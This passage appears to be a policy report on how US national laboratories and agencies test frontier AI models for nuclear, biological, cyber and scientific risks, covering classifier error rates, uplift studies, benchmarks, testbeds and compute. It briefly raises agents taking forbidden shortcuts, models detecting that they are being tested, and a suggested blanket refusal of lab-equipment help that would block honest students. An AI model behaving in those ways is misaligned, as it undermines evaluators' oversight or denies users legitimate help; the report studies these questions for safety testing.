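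If the filter's true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent harmless prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for small *p*. With 85 harmless prompts, the bound is 3/85, or roughly 3.5%. A filter that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 30 would therefore have had about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on this test.

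The table applies the same rule to a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

| Harmless prompts tested, with no false alarms | 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate | Possible false alarms in a million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 85 (approximate size of Anthropic's harmless set) | 3.5% | 35,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

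The real false-alarm rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't distinguish a filter that raises a handful of false alarms from one that raises 35,000. If 100 dangerous conversations were hidden among the million, the filter would catch about 95 of them at its reported detection rate. Reviewers would then have to read about 370 flagged conversations to find each dangerous one if there were 35,000 false alarms, but only about two if there were 100.

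The calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the test prompts, but Anthropic says that they were "more complex and surprising". During a period of conflict in the Middle East, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news, so its false-alarm rate on its own is above zero. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second tool that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to show that they were harmless. This design is sensible and may well keep the reviewers' workload manageable.

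The detection rate is uncertain too. With 12 misses in 231, the true miss rate on prompts of this kind could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. A determined weapons program would presumably try to disguise its questions, so its prompts might be harder to catch than the synthetic ones. Anthropic reports one result from live use, in which the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of its own red-teamers entered during routine testing, without knowing the classifier was running. A blind test like this is better evidence than another round of synthetic prompts, but Anthropic does not say how many prompts the red-teamers tried or whether any got through.

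Another problem with the preliminary test is that Anthropic refined the classifier over several rounds. If the reported rates come from prompts it had already used to improve the classifier, they overstate how well it works. Anthropic doesn't say whether it set aside unused prompts for the final test. NNSA could settle this without revealing secrets by reporting the classifier's results on prompts Anthropic had never seen. The Department of Energy's *AI*, a web page about the technology's role in national security, gives no figures for the classifier, so the reported rates rest on Anthropic's account.

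### Other developers' models

According to the same Department of Energy page, DOE, through NNSA, leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. The page doesn't name any models, companies or results. The agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 allow classified testing of models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which may give NNSA access to them. No public account of nuclear-risk testing on those companies' models, or on OpenAI's, is nearly as detailed as what has been published about Claude.

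Anthropic hoped that other developers would copy the classifier. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier. It may be harder than that, since each company would have to connect the classifier to its own systems and check how it performed on its own users' questions, which may differ. NNSA would also have to check the labels again if a company changed the test set.

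The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a program on nuclear and radiological threats. The Forum's members are trying to agree on which threats matter, how to test for them and how to reduce them. The program also covers attacks on sites that handle nuclear or radioactive material. Companies can probably do more of the work on these attacks themselves, because planning an attack on a hospital's radiation source doesn't require knowing how a nuclear weapon works. Government testers are more useful for weapons design, where there is no substitute for them.

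A company can filter only the conversations it can see, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately without the filter. Zhang and Henderson suggest that the law might treat only a closed model's outputs as "born secret" if the company can stop it from revealing Restricted Data, but might treat downloadable weights themselves as "born secret" if the public can extract the same data from them. The developer can't recall the weights after release, so a nuclear test matters most for open-weight models and has to happen before release. A small developer may not know whom in the government to ask for a test. Zhang and Henderson argue that informal conversations might be enough for a few big companies, but that everyone else needs clear thresholds and a defined process.

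They also want the government to test AI systems that can do scientific research on their own, which might work out secrets that appeared nowhere in their training data. Testers would have to give such a system software tools and a long task instead of just a list of questions, record each step, and have cleared experts judge whether the finished work amounted to Restricted Data. This would take much more expert time than marking short answers. The test would also have to run on a secure network from the start, because nobody would know in advance when the system might produce something classified.

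All this effort assumes that keeping the information secret still does some good. Zhang and Henderson are not sure it will if ordinary people get models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and they suggest that governments might then do better to focus on later steps toward a weapon. Phillips made a similar point in 1976, when he hoped his paper design would lead to stronger safeguards on plutonium, which a bomb-maker would still need. Testing would still be useful in that case, because a government would want to know that secrecy no longer worked before relying on other barriers.

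### Did the Pentagon dispute stop the work?

On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute was unrelated to testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon made the designation official within a week, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would challenge it in court (Fortune, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

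Trump's order covered the whole government, including NNSA. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an agency spokesperson as saying that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Trump gave agencies six months to phase the technology out, a period that ended in late August. Testing a model for dangers requires an agreement with the company and a working copy of the model on a government system. DOE's review would presumably have covered both, even if one could argue that such testing isn't use in the sense Trump meant.

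The outcome of the review has not been made public. The best evidence that testing could have continued comes from another part of the government. Intelligence agencies worked with Anthropic to look for weaknesses in highly secure government computer systems using Mythos, a sister model of Claude, according to a US official quoted in the Associated Press report *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The model found some within hours, though the official cautioned that it could not necessarily exploit them that quickly. So by June at least some agencies were cooperating with the company despite the dispute. But they were using the model to test government computers, and the report does not mention NNSA. An agency that badly wants a model's help may find a way around a ban more readily than one that only wants to check the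 model for risks.

Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about the testing of each model, don't settle the matter either. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic gave its conclusions under a heading that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The summary of findings for Claude Opus 5, released in July, had headings for chemical and biological risks and for autonomy, but none for nuclear risks. The dispute may explain the change, but Anthropic had also reorganized its assessments around separate risk reports, which could explain it instead.

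If NNSA did stop, the classifier would have kept working, because Anthropic runs it on its own systems. But Anthropic would have lost the experts who could tell it when the indicators needed updating, and NNSA would have lost the chance to examine new versions of the model it knew best.

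## What have the laboratories and centers tested in biology, cybersecurity and science?

The laboratories and research centers have published far more about testing AI models in biology, cybersecurity and general science than NNSA has about testing them for nuclear weapons risks, so outsiders can check some of the methods as well as the conclusions. Los Alamos watched novices do genetic engineering with ChatGPT's help, RAND tested models on biology, MITRE tested their hacking ability, and Argonne developed ways to evaluate them as research assistants. Nearly all of this work concerns models that the public could already use, or tools that scientists and electric utilities were considering.

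### The Los Alamos experiment

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it would work with Los Alamos to measure how much its models could help people with hands-on biology. It planned to test GPT-4o and a real-time voice system it had not yet released. Experts and novices would do harmless tasks, such as putting foreign DNA into bacteria or separating cells in a centrifuge, as stand-ins for work that could be dangerous. OpenAI's earlier tests had used written answers, and it noted that describing a laboratory technique is much easier than carrying it out. With the newer models, a confused novice could point a camera at the bench and ask what to do next.

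The results came out 17 months later, and the study was smaller than the one OpenAI had announced. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested no experts, and participants typed their questions instead of using voice and video. The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly split them into two groups of five. The control group had only the internet, while the other group also had ChatGPT o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

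Each participant had to insert a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try again. The researchers used mass spectrometry to check for the protein.

| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day one on the first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
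| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Mass spectrometry confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

These differences could easily be due to chance. If ChatGPT made no difference, and the same four people would have finished on the first attempt in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. With only five people in each, the groups would have to differ by at least four people to reach the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

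The researchers acknowledge this and describe their results only as consistent with uplift. Five months earlier, in the newsletter *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), Los Alamos National Laboratory had made the stronger claim that the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills.

The study had two problems that more participants would not have fixed. A specialist helped people who got stuck, so the pass rates probably overstate what either group could have done without that help. The task was also too easy. Most people could do it without ChatGPT, so the test couldn't have detected much uplift even if the model was very helpful. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making such tasks harder by limiting the time, leaving out some reagents or mislabeling samples.

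The researchers learned more from watching people work. In preliminary trials, a voice-and-video version of ChatGPT often gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 version seemed to fix this, but some users found its answers so long that reading them slowed the experiment. The researchers suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. This might hold back a malicious novice, but it would also hold back many honest students.

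Uplift tests are slow. The results of this one appeared 15 months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and Romero-Severson and colleagues say that nobody could run such an experiment for every new model. They recommend running one or more large experiments, perhaps through a consortium, to find out exactly where models help people. Testers could then build automated benchmarks from those findings and run them on each new model.

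Los Alamos has the laboratory, instruments and ethics board for such an experiment. But it paid for the pilot from its internal research program, which does not guarantee a budget to repeat it.

A larger trial outside the national laboratories reached a similarly uncertain result. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, half the novices had only the internet and half also had mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group with models was not statistically significantly more likely to complete all the core tasks needed to synthesize a virus from scratch, but it did better on 16 of 17 steps. Because the same people attempted many of the steps, a few unusually capable participants could have raised their group's results on most of them. The models may well have helped a little, and neither trial provides much evidence about models released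 since.

### RAND's work on biology

In RAND's best-known biology experiment, red teams planned biological attacks with or without help from language models, and RAND compared how viable the plans were. The difference was not statistically significant, according to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism* (2024). The RAND researchers concluded that the models could not usefully assist with planning such an attack. The report came out in January 2024, so its results cover only models from 2023 or earlier. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

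The next year, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which took nearly the opposite view. It gave examples of models' guidance and argued that models could already help a motivated user develop biological weapons. Better models may explain part of the change, but the two papers also used different kinds of evidence. The 2024 experiment compared people who had a model with people who didn't. Examples of good guidance can't show how much more a model helps than a search engine and a library would. But an experiment on planning can miss help that matters only later, when the attacker is trying to make something work. Neither paper refutes the other, and a government would want both kinds of evidence.

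RAND's newer evaluations mostly test the models directly, without human volunteers. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had models answer biology questions and write protocols for common laboratory techniques. They used software to grade the answers because expert graders are expensive and slow. Automated grading is useful for standing capacity because a center can rerun its test whenever a new model comes out. But a grader that processes only text can't check whether a protocol matches the equipment actually in the laboratory.

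*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in a smaller set of difficult tasks, which experts think are more relevant to real risks. An average score can hide these gains. For example, every model might get the same 80 questions right on a 100-question test. If a new model answers 15 of the 20 remaining hard questions correctly and its predecessor answered 5, the overall score rises only from 85% to 95%, even though the score on the hard questions triples.

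In June 2026, RAND published a test of seven AI agents, which are models that can use software and take several steps on their own. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave the agents biological tasks and checked whether they chose suitable specialist software. The team then did case studies with the programs EVEscape, which predicts mutations that could help a virus evade immunity, and ESM3, which generates designs for proteins.

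The agents managed the first steps of using such tools, which could reduce the expertise an attacker needs. RAND studied only these early stages, so the study doesn't show that an agent could design a working weapon. The researchers recommend targeted tests of that ability. Such tests would be harder to run and publish safely, since a thorough one might produce a dangerous design.

### Testing models as hackers

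MITRE began work in spring 2024 on a way to measure how well language models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. It published the method the following February as *OCCULT* (2025), with three benchmarks. In some of the tests, the model acts as an attacker in CyberLayer, MITRE's detailed simulation of cyber operations. Unlike a written exam, these tests show whether a model can act on what it knows, and they put no real network at risk.

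MITRE found that models in Meta's Llama and Mistral's Mixtral families did much better than earlier models. Both families are open-weight, so MITRE could test them without asking the developers for special access.

These results also no longer reflect what models can do. By June 2026, intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in highly secure government systems, a far more advanced task than beating an older Llama model in a simulation. MITRE's framework and simulator are probably still more useful than its scores, because MITRE can use them to test newer models.

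Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has worked more on how to evaluate models than on ranking them. In February 2024, it and OpenAI published recommendations for evaluating language models on cybersecurity. The two organizations argued that testers should use realistic tasks because factual quizzes reveal little about whether a model can do a security job. Oak Ridge has had a Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research since 2023, which studies how adversaries might attack AI systems or use them to cause harm.

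### Livermore's two testbeds

Lawrence Livermore and DOE's energy cybersecurity office launched the Mjölnir testbed in April 2026 for utilities and other organizations that want to use AI in the power system. Users upload a model and choose attacks to run against it, according to DOE's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026). Some attacks are designed to manipulate the model's behavior, and others to extract private information from it.

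A utility might upload a model that forecasts electricity demand to Mjölnir, for example, to see whether small changes to the input data make the forecast wildly wrong. Mjölnir measures how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely and to leak sensitive data. It also measures how well the model performs when something fails or an attacker has compromised part of the system. Users can compare models to see which is most robust and by how much.

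Mjölnir tests whether a utility can rely on a model that is under attack. This is useful work, but it doesn't measure whether a frontier model is dangerous. A model could pass easily and still be very good at helping someone break into a power company.

Livermore and the same DOE office released Stormbreaker in July, and it comes closer to measuring danger. It tests language models and agents in simulated power systems and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), operators can use it to test how well AI performs defensive tasks and attacks.

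One of Stormbreaker's two main methods is "configuration transfer", in which the tester changes one part of the setup, such as the prompt, the tools or the environment, and measures the effect. Suppose an agent can't find the cause of a simulated fault at a substation, but succeeds once it can read the equipment's logs. The tester learns that the agent needed the logs, and that the first result understated its ability. The method makes elicitation part of the experiment, whereas many tests leave it to the tester's skill and patience.

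In "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario harder until the model fails. This should keep the test useful for longer than a fixed list of questions, because a better model gets further before it fails.

DOE presents this as an alternative to a single fixed threshold, but under the cyber order of June 2026 the government needs a threshold to decide which models count as "covered". An agent might fall below that threshold with one set of tools and above it with another. NSA would have to decide which setup counts, and configuration transfer could at least show how much that choice matters.

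DOE has not published results from either testbed or named the models it has run on them. The testbeds are best regarded as equipment that could support frontier testing, particularly of threats to the power grid, which few AI companies could simulate as well as a national laboratory can.

### Argonne's research assistants

Argonne began evaluating models because it wanted AI that scientists could trust, including its own scientific model, AuroraGPT. Its researchers published their method as *EAIRA* (2025), which combines four kinds of test. The researchers use multiple-choice questions to check a model's knowledge and open-ended problems to check its reasoning. In "lab-style" experiments, a scientist works through a real research problem with the model. "Field-style" experiments automatically collect and assess what researchers ask a model in their ordinary work. The paper also covers a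 chemistry risk test that Argonne made with Livermore.

*EAIRA* (Cappello, 2025), a September 2025 update on the method, describes how quickly some of these tests became outdated. For one benchmark, researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 4,425 multiple-choice questions from 885 astronomy articles, then checked 200 by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score when they published the results in July 2024. By the time of the update, the benchmark was probably close to saturated, meaning that the top models score too well for it to distinguish between them. A model could easily write more questions, but checking them takes experts' time.

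A harder benchmark, SciCode, has 80 scientific programming problems that break down into 338 smaller ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, solved only 7.7% of the main problems, which is weak evidence of how current models would do. The design is still good because a computer can mark the answers by running the code, whereas most answers in biology are harder to check.

The lab-style experiments are a more interesting model for government testing. A scientist brings an unpublished problem, an AI specialist helps write the prompts, and they record every exchange along with the scientist's judgment of it. Argonne ran five of these experiments, which took more than 25 hours and 125 prompts. In one, several models tried to plan a solution to an equation for air flowing near the speed of sound. Claude 3 and Llama 3 each got a C, GPT-4o got a D and GPT-3.5 got an F. None proposed the technique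 the scientist had in mind until he asked for it.

The results were more mixed on a problem in quantum entanglement. GPT-4o found relevant papers that the researcher hadn't known about, and o1 understood the problem but couldn't suggest a way forward, so the researcher proposed one. A single percentage score would have left out most of this detail.

Cappello considers this the best way to measure how useful a model is to science, but says it doesn't scale and that scientists have to repeat it as models improve. The same pairing could work for dangerous subjects, with a cleared weapons scientist or a virologist bringing the problem. Cappello also recommends running evaluations in enclaves, which are closed computing environments, so that developers can't train models on the questions.

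### What did 1,500 scientists find out in a day?

On February 28, 2025, nine DOE laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, held a "1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session" with OpenAI and Anthropic. About 1,500 scientists attended. OpenAI supplied models including o3-mini, and Anthropic supplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had launched that week.

According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, participants in the AI jam session each brought a hard problem from their own field, tried to solve it with the models and recorded what happened. The rules in Argonne National Laboratory's *1000-Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) let them work in small teams and use other AI models or tools for comparison, as long as they kept the records. In *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session*, Argonne promised only an "early estimate" of how the tools might help scientists.

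That promise was sensible, because the event was not designed as a controlled experiment. It could show which tasks scientists wanted help with and reveal failures nobody had thought to test for. It could also supply problems for future benchmarks, which Oak Ridge gave as one of the event's purposes. Few AI companies could arrange for hundreds of specialists to write down where a model goes wrong in their own fields.

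But the session couldn't reliably rank the models. The scientists chose their own problems, so a model that solved a larger share might simply have had easier ones. No group worked without AI, so nobody could measure how much time the models saved. The participants were volunteers and judged the answers themselves. Ideas that looked promising during the session might also have failed later in the laboratory. And because the participants were trying to do science, the results provide almost no evidence of what a malicious user could get the models to do.

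Much of the public evidence is anecdotal. In *It's Time to Jam*, Plata and Yazak describe Paul Baity of Brookhaven, who spent the day developing code for a physics problem. He had previously found ChatGPT good at writing small Python programs, though it sometimes made mistakes. Stories like this don't give an error rate, though they might persuade a colleague to try the tool.

The size of the record is uncertain. Cappello counts more than 2,800 problems and 15,000 assessed responses, or about five responses per problem. OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* gives more than 4,000 research questions and 20,000 prompts. The figures may differ because, for example, one count includes all prompts and the other only those with an assessment. Anyone turning the records into a benchmark will first have to resolve this discrepancy.

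Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) called the event the first of several and said models from other companies would follow. The series would be more informative if the organizers kept some problems the same across events and assigned them to models at random.

### How much of this was testing before release?

The table groups the work by when and why the testing took place, though some of it fits more than one group. For instance, the scientists at the jam session used released models to see whether the laboratories should adopt them.

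| Group | Work | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models before release | Possibly the preliminary Los Alamos trials with voice and video | Observations of users, with no scores |
| Released models | Los Alamos study of o1 | Results for ten people |
| Released models | RAND's 2024 attack-planning experiment | No significant difference |
| Released models, as far as is publicly known | RAND's later biology evaluations | Findings on benchmarks and agents |
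| Released models | MITRE's OCCULT | Benchmark and simulation results |
| Tools for scientists' own use | Argonne's EAIRA | Scores and detailed case studies |
| Tools for scientists' own use | The 2025 jam session | Rough counts and anecdotes |
| Tools for utilities and other energy users | Mjölnir and Stormbreaker | None |

None of this work clearly tested a frontier model before its release, and only the Los Alamos trials could plausibly have done so. OpenAI had said that the study would include an unreleased voice system, and the researchers later described using an interface less polished than the public ones. They don't say whether OpenAI had already released that version when they tried it. All the pass rates they published are for o1.

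The laboratories may have done more testing in secret. Department of Energy scientists can join the Commerce center's tests of unreleased models through the TRAINS taskforce, and the department reports working with others on red-team tests for risks including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It doesn't name the models or say whether they had already been released. No test before release is publicly confirmed in any of these three fields, and at most one project comes close.

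## What do cleared staff, classified facilities and supercomputers add to a test?

Almost none of the published testing in biology, cybersecurity and science seems to have needed a security clearance, a classified network or a supercomputer. Universities and private companies could have done much of it. The case for using the laboratories as permanent testers is therefore strongest for tests that only their assets make possible.

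### Cleared staff

Cleared specialists can write and grade questions whose answers are secret, which a thorough nuclear test requires. They can also notice when a model reveals a secret that nobody asked about. For example, a model might answer a harmless question about metallurgy and mention a tolerance that the government has never released. An uncleared grader, not knowing the tolerance is secret, would mark the answer as helpful.

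Cleared staff can also compare a model's answer with classified records. If a model suggests a fix for a problem in making a weapon, intelligence files might show that the problem delayed a real weapons program by two years, or that every program solved it in a week. The answer is equally correct in both cases, but a government should worry much more about the first.

In cybersecurity, the target of the test may itself be secret, as it was when intelligence agencies tried Anthropic's Mythos on classified government systems. Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing on June 11, 2026, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, citing the head of the NSA. An official has since told the Associated Press only that the model found weaknesses, which is a very different result from breaking in. Only people with clearances can check which account is right. The Associated Press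 also reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders later wrote that Mythos models were good at such work but not uniquely good, though these experts could compare models only on ordinary software and not on the classified systems.

Many dangerous subjects have a large open literature, so uncleared experts can write good tests of them. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Since a private company could publish it, DualChem probably doesn't depend on classified facts, though cleared chemists might still want to add a short classified supplement.

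Clearances add the least to tests of a model's own behavior, such as whether an agent takes a forbidden shortcut, because these tests don't involve state secrets. Classifying such a test would probably make it worse, because fewer people could work on it and outside researchers couldn't point out its flaws.

An agency that plans to use an AI agent on classified work, however, will want to see how the agent behaves there. Classified files might also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested, since they are unlikely to resemble the published tests in its training data. But nobody seems to have shown that this works, and a tester could first try realistic private files from a willing company.

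A classified test also needs cleared machine-learning specialists to elicit the model's capabilities, and they may come from the developer. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that some of its researchers had clearances and would advise the laboratories on AI safety. The government would have to decide how far to rely on help from the company whose model it was testing.

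### Remote access or a local copy?

In most tests, the model's weights stay on the developer's computers, and the tester sends prompts over the internet. For a classified test, a cloud company can put the weights on an approved network, as Amazon did for NNSA's first tests of Claude, or a laboratory can run the model itself.

| | Remote access | Weights on an isolated laboratory network |
|---|---|---|
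| Classified prompts | Not allowed | Allowed, up to the level approved for the network |
| Who can see the test | The developer, unless its systems and contract prevent this | The laboratory and others with clearance and a need to know |
| Version of the model | The developer can switch to a newer one quickly, or change it without telling the tester | Fixed until someone delivers another copy |
| Fine-tuning and inspecting the model's internal workings | Only what the developer offers | Possible, if the contract and hardware permit |
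| Online tools for an agent | Available | The tester has to build local substitutes |
| Who guards the weights | The developer | The laboratory guards its copy, and the developer guards the original |

Testing on an isolated network can make a model look weaker than it is, because an agent that can't search the web or download software may fail a task it would finish easily with internet access. Testers would need to keep up-to-date local copies of software libraries and reference material.

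Remote access also carries a risk of theft. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Chinese state-linked hackers have used stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use an online service, to get at sensitive data. Someone who stole a tester's key could query a model that has no safeguards until the developer noticed and canceled the key. Stolen weights are worse, because nobody can cancel them. The laboratory would be to blame if its copy leaked, but the developer would lose its most valuable property and the public would face whatever the thief did with the model.

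Before a laboratory can load the weights onto a secure computer, an official has to authorize the whole system to handle the data. Federal agencies generally work out how much harm a breach would cause, choose and install protections, and have an assessor test them. The official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the agency keeps monitoring the system. The room needs its own approval, which covers things like locks, alarms and who may enter.

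A new model is harder to review than ordinary software because reviewers can read a program's source code but can't tell what a model will do by reading a trillion weights. If officials treat each set of weights as new software that needs a full review, the test could easily come too late for the model's release. They could instead approve a standard sealed setup in advance and treat changing the weights inside it as routine, which might save more time than a faster computer would.

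### The model on Venado

Los Alamos has already run a leading commercial model on an isolated network. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (*NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models*, 2025), by the end of August the laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network, where scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share it.

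OpenAI and the laboratory installed o3 for research, not to test it, and the public had been using the model since April. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed uses such as studying how plutonium ages. Another listed use, "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats", might include some testing, but the laboratory didn't explain the phrase. OpenAI hoped the partnership would lead to wider work on model safety in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields.

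The installation does show that a developer will let a weapons laboratory hold the weights of one of its best models. The delivery came three to four months after the agreement, which is far too long for a test that has to be finished before a release. A second delivery should be quicker because the machine and the working relationship already exist. But OpenAI has released many models since o3, and each would need its own delivery or some other secure transfer.

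The terms would also have to change for testing. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" for work on nuclear security. That's a reasonable condition for a company lending its product to weapons scientists, but in a test it could let the company reject experiments that might embarrass it.

Vox reports that moving Venado cut off a number of other scientists' open research projects. A laboratory that wanted to test models with both public and classified questions would need two machines, or would have to finish all the open work before moving the model to a classified system.

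### Wet laboratories and simulated power grids

Some of the laboratories' most useful facilities for testing are unclassified. A biology test with human volunteers rarely needs a high-containment laboratory for dangerous microbes, because testers can use harmless substitutes, as Los Alamos National Laboratory did in its study of ChatGPT. Many universities could provide the benches and instruments, so the laboratories' advantage here is that their biologists work close to people who understand weapons.

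Industrial control is more specialized. An agent that can break into an office network may be unable to open a circuit breaker at a substation, and testers can't let it practice on a working grid. In addition to Livermore's Mjölnir and Stormbreaker testbeds, there is Sandia's Scaled Testing for AI Systems (STAISYS), which evaluates AI in simulated energy infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure*. The value of such a simulation depends on how closely it matches real equipment, and a laboratory that works with utilities every day can probably get the details right more often than an AI company can. Those details may be sensitive, but a tester could simulate a generic substation on an unclassified system and use a classified one only for copies of real sites.

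### How much computing does a test need?

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fill one terabyte of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to the chips that run the model. The model needs additional memory for the text it is processing.

Venado has 2,560 chips that combine a processor with an Nvidia Hopper GPU, and 920 more that have no GPU. The Next Platform, a trade publication, assumes that each GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory, or about 240 terabytes in all. If so, eleven GPUs would be just enough to hold the model's weights. Sixteen would leave about half a terabyte for working memory, and at sixteen GPUs per copy the whole machine could run 160 copies at once. With two bytes per parameter, it could run about half as many.

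The number of calculations also matters. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a trillion-parameter model does about 2 × 10¹² operations per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they would need less computation than the estimates below.

Venado's builders announced a peak AI performance of 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second, but didn't state the numerical precision of those operations, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Los Alamos National Laboratory unveils new Venado supercomputer*. The estimates here use half that figure, since such peaks tend to reflect ideal conditions. For running a model, they use an assumed 10% of that half, because generating text leaves the chips idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. For training, which is more efficient, they use an assumed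 40%. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

| Job for a trillion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations | Time on all of Venado |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 exam questions, 2,000 tokens each | 20 million | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 80 seconds |
| 1,000 agent tasks, 10 runs each, a million tokens a run | 10 billion | 2 × 10²² | 11 hours |
| 100 agent tasks, 3,000 runs each, a million tokens a run | 300 billion | 6 × 10²³ | 2 weeks |
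| Training the model from scratch | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 23 months |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low, but the gap between testing and training is much larger. The test with 10,000 agent runs takes one six-thousandth as many operations as training. A tester using a tenth of Venado could finish it in less than five days. For an unclassified test, a tester could rent computing or use the developer's.

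Scale matters more when the tester is looking for rare behavior. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which is why the third job in the table is so large. A supercomputer could therefore be quite useful for tests of behavior, even though clearances add little to them.

Fine-tuning, in which the tester trains the model further to bring out an ability, also takes more hardware. A common method adjusts every parameter and needs about 16 bytes of memory for each. For the trillion-parameter model that comes to 16 terabytes, so the tester needs at least 167 of Venado's GPUs instead of 16. Methods that adjust only a small set of added parameters need less hardware and may be good enough for many tests.

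More GPUs let a tester do more agent runs at once, but they don't make each run much shorter. At 50 tokens a second, a run in which the model generates 500,000 tokens takes almost three hours, plus any time spent waiting for software tools.

### Which machines could testers actually use?

A laboratory's total computing power is a poor guide to what it can offer testers. Gary Grider, the computing chief at Los Alamos, told The Next Platform that the laboratory doesn't buy many GPUs for its weapons simulations. The simulations access memory so irregularly, he said, that GPUs are no better than ordinary processors. The big machines Los Alamos buys for that work would run a language model slowly. Livermore's El Capitan and Oak Ridge's Frontier use AMD accelerators, and Argonne's Aurora uses Intel's, according to the Department of Energy. A developer that wrote its software for Nvidia chips might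 have to adapt it before running it on those machines.

Even chips from the right manufacturer may be too old to run some current models well. According to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, US intelligence agencies don't have enough of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos reportedly runs on older chips. The White House has approved $9 billion for new chips, but Congress had yet to agree when the report came out. Venado's Hopper chips are a generation older than Blackwell, so a model that fits in Venado's memory might still run badly.

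Los Alamos National Laboratory is adding two newer supercomputers, Mission and Vision. The laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) says their GPUs will have more than 12 times the AI performance of Venado's. The laboratory expected the first part of Mission, called Starlight, in late 2026, and full deployment of both machines in 2027 and 2028.

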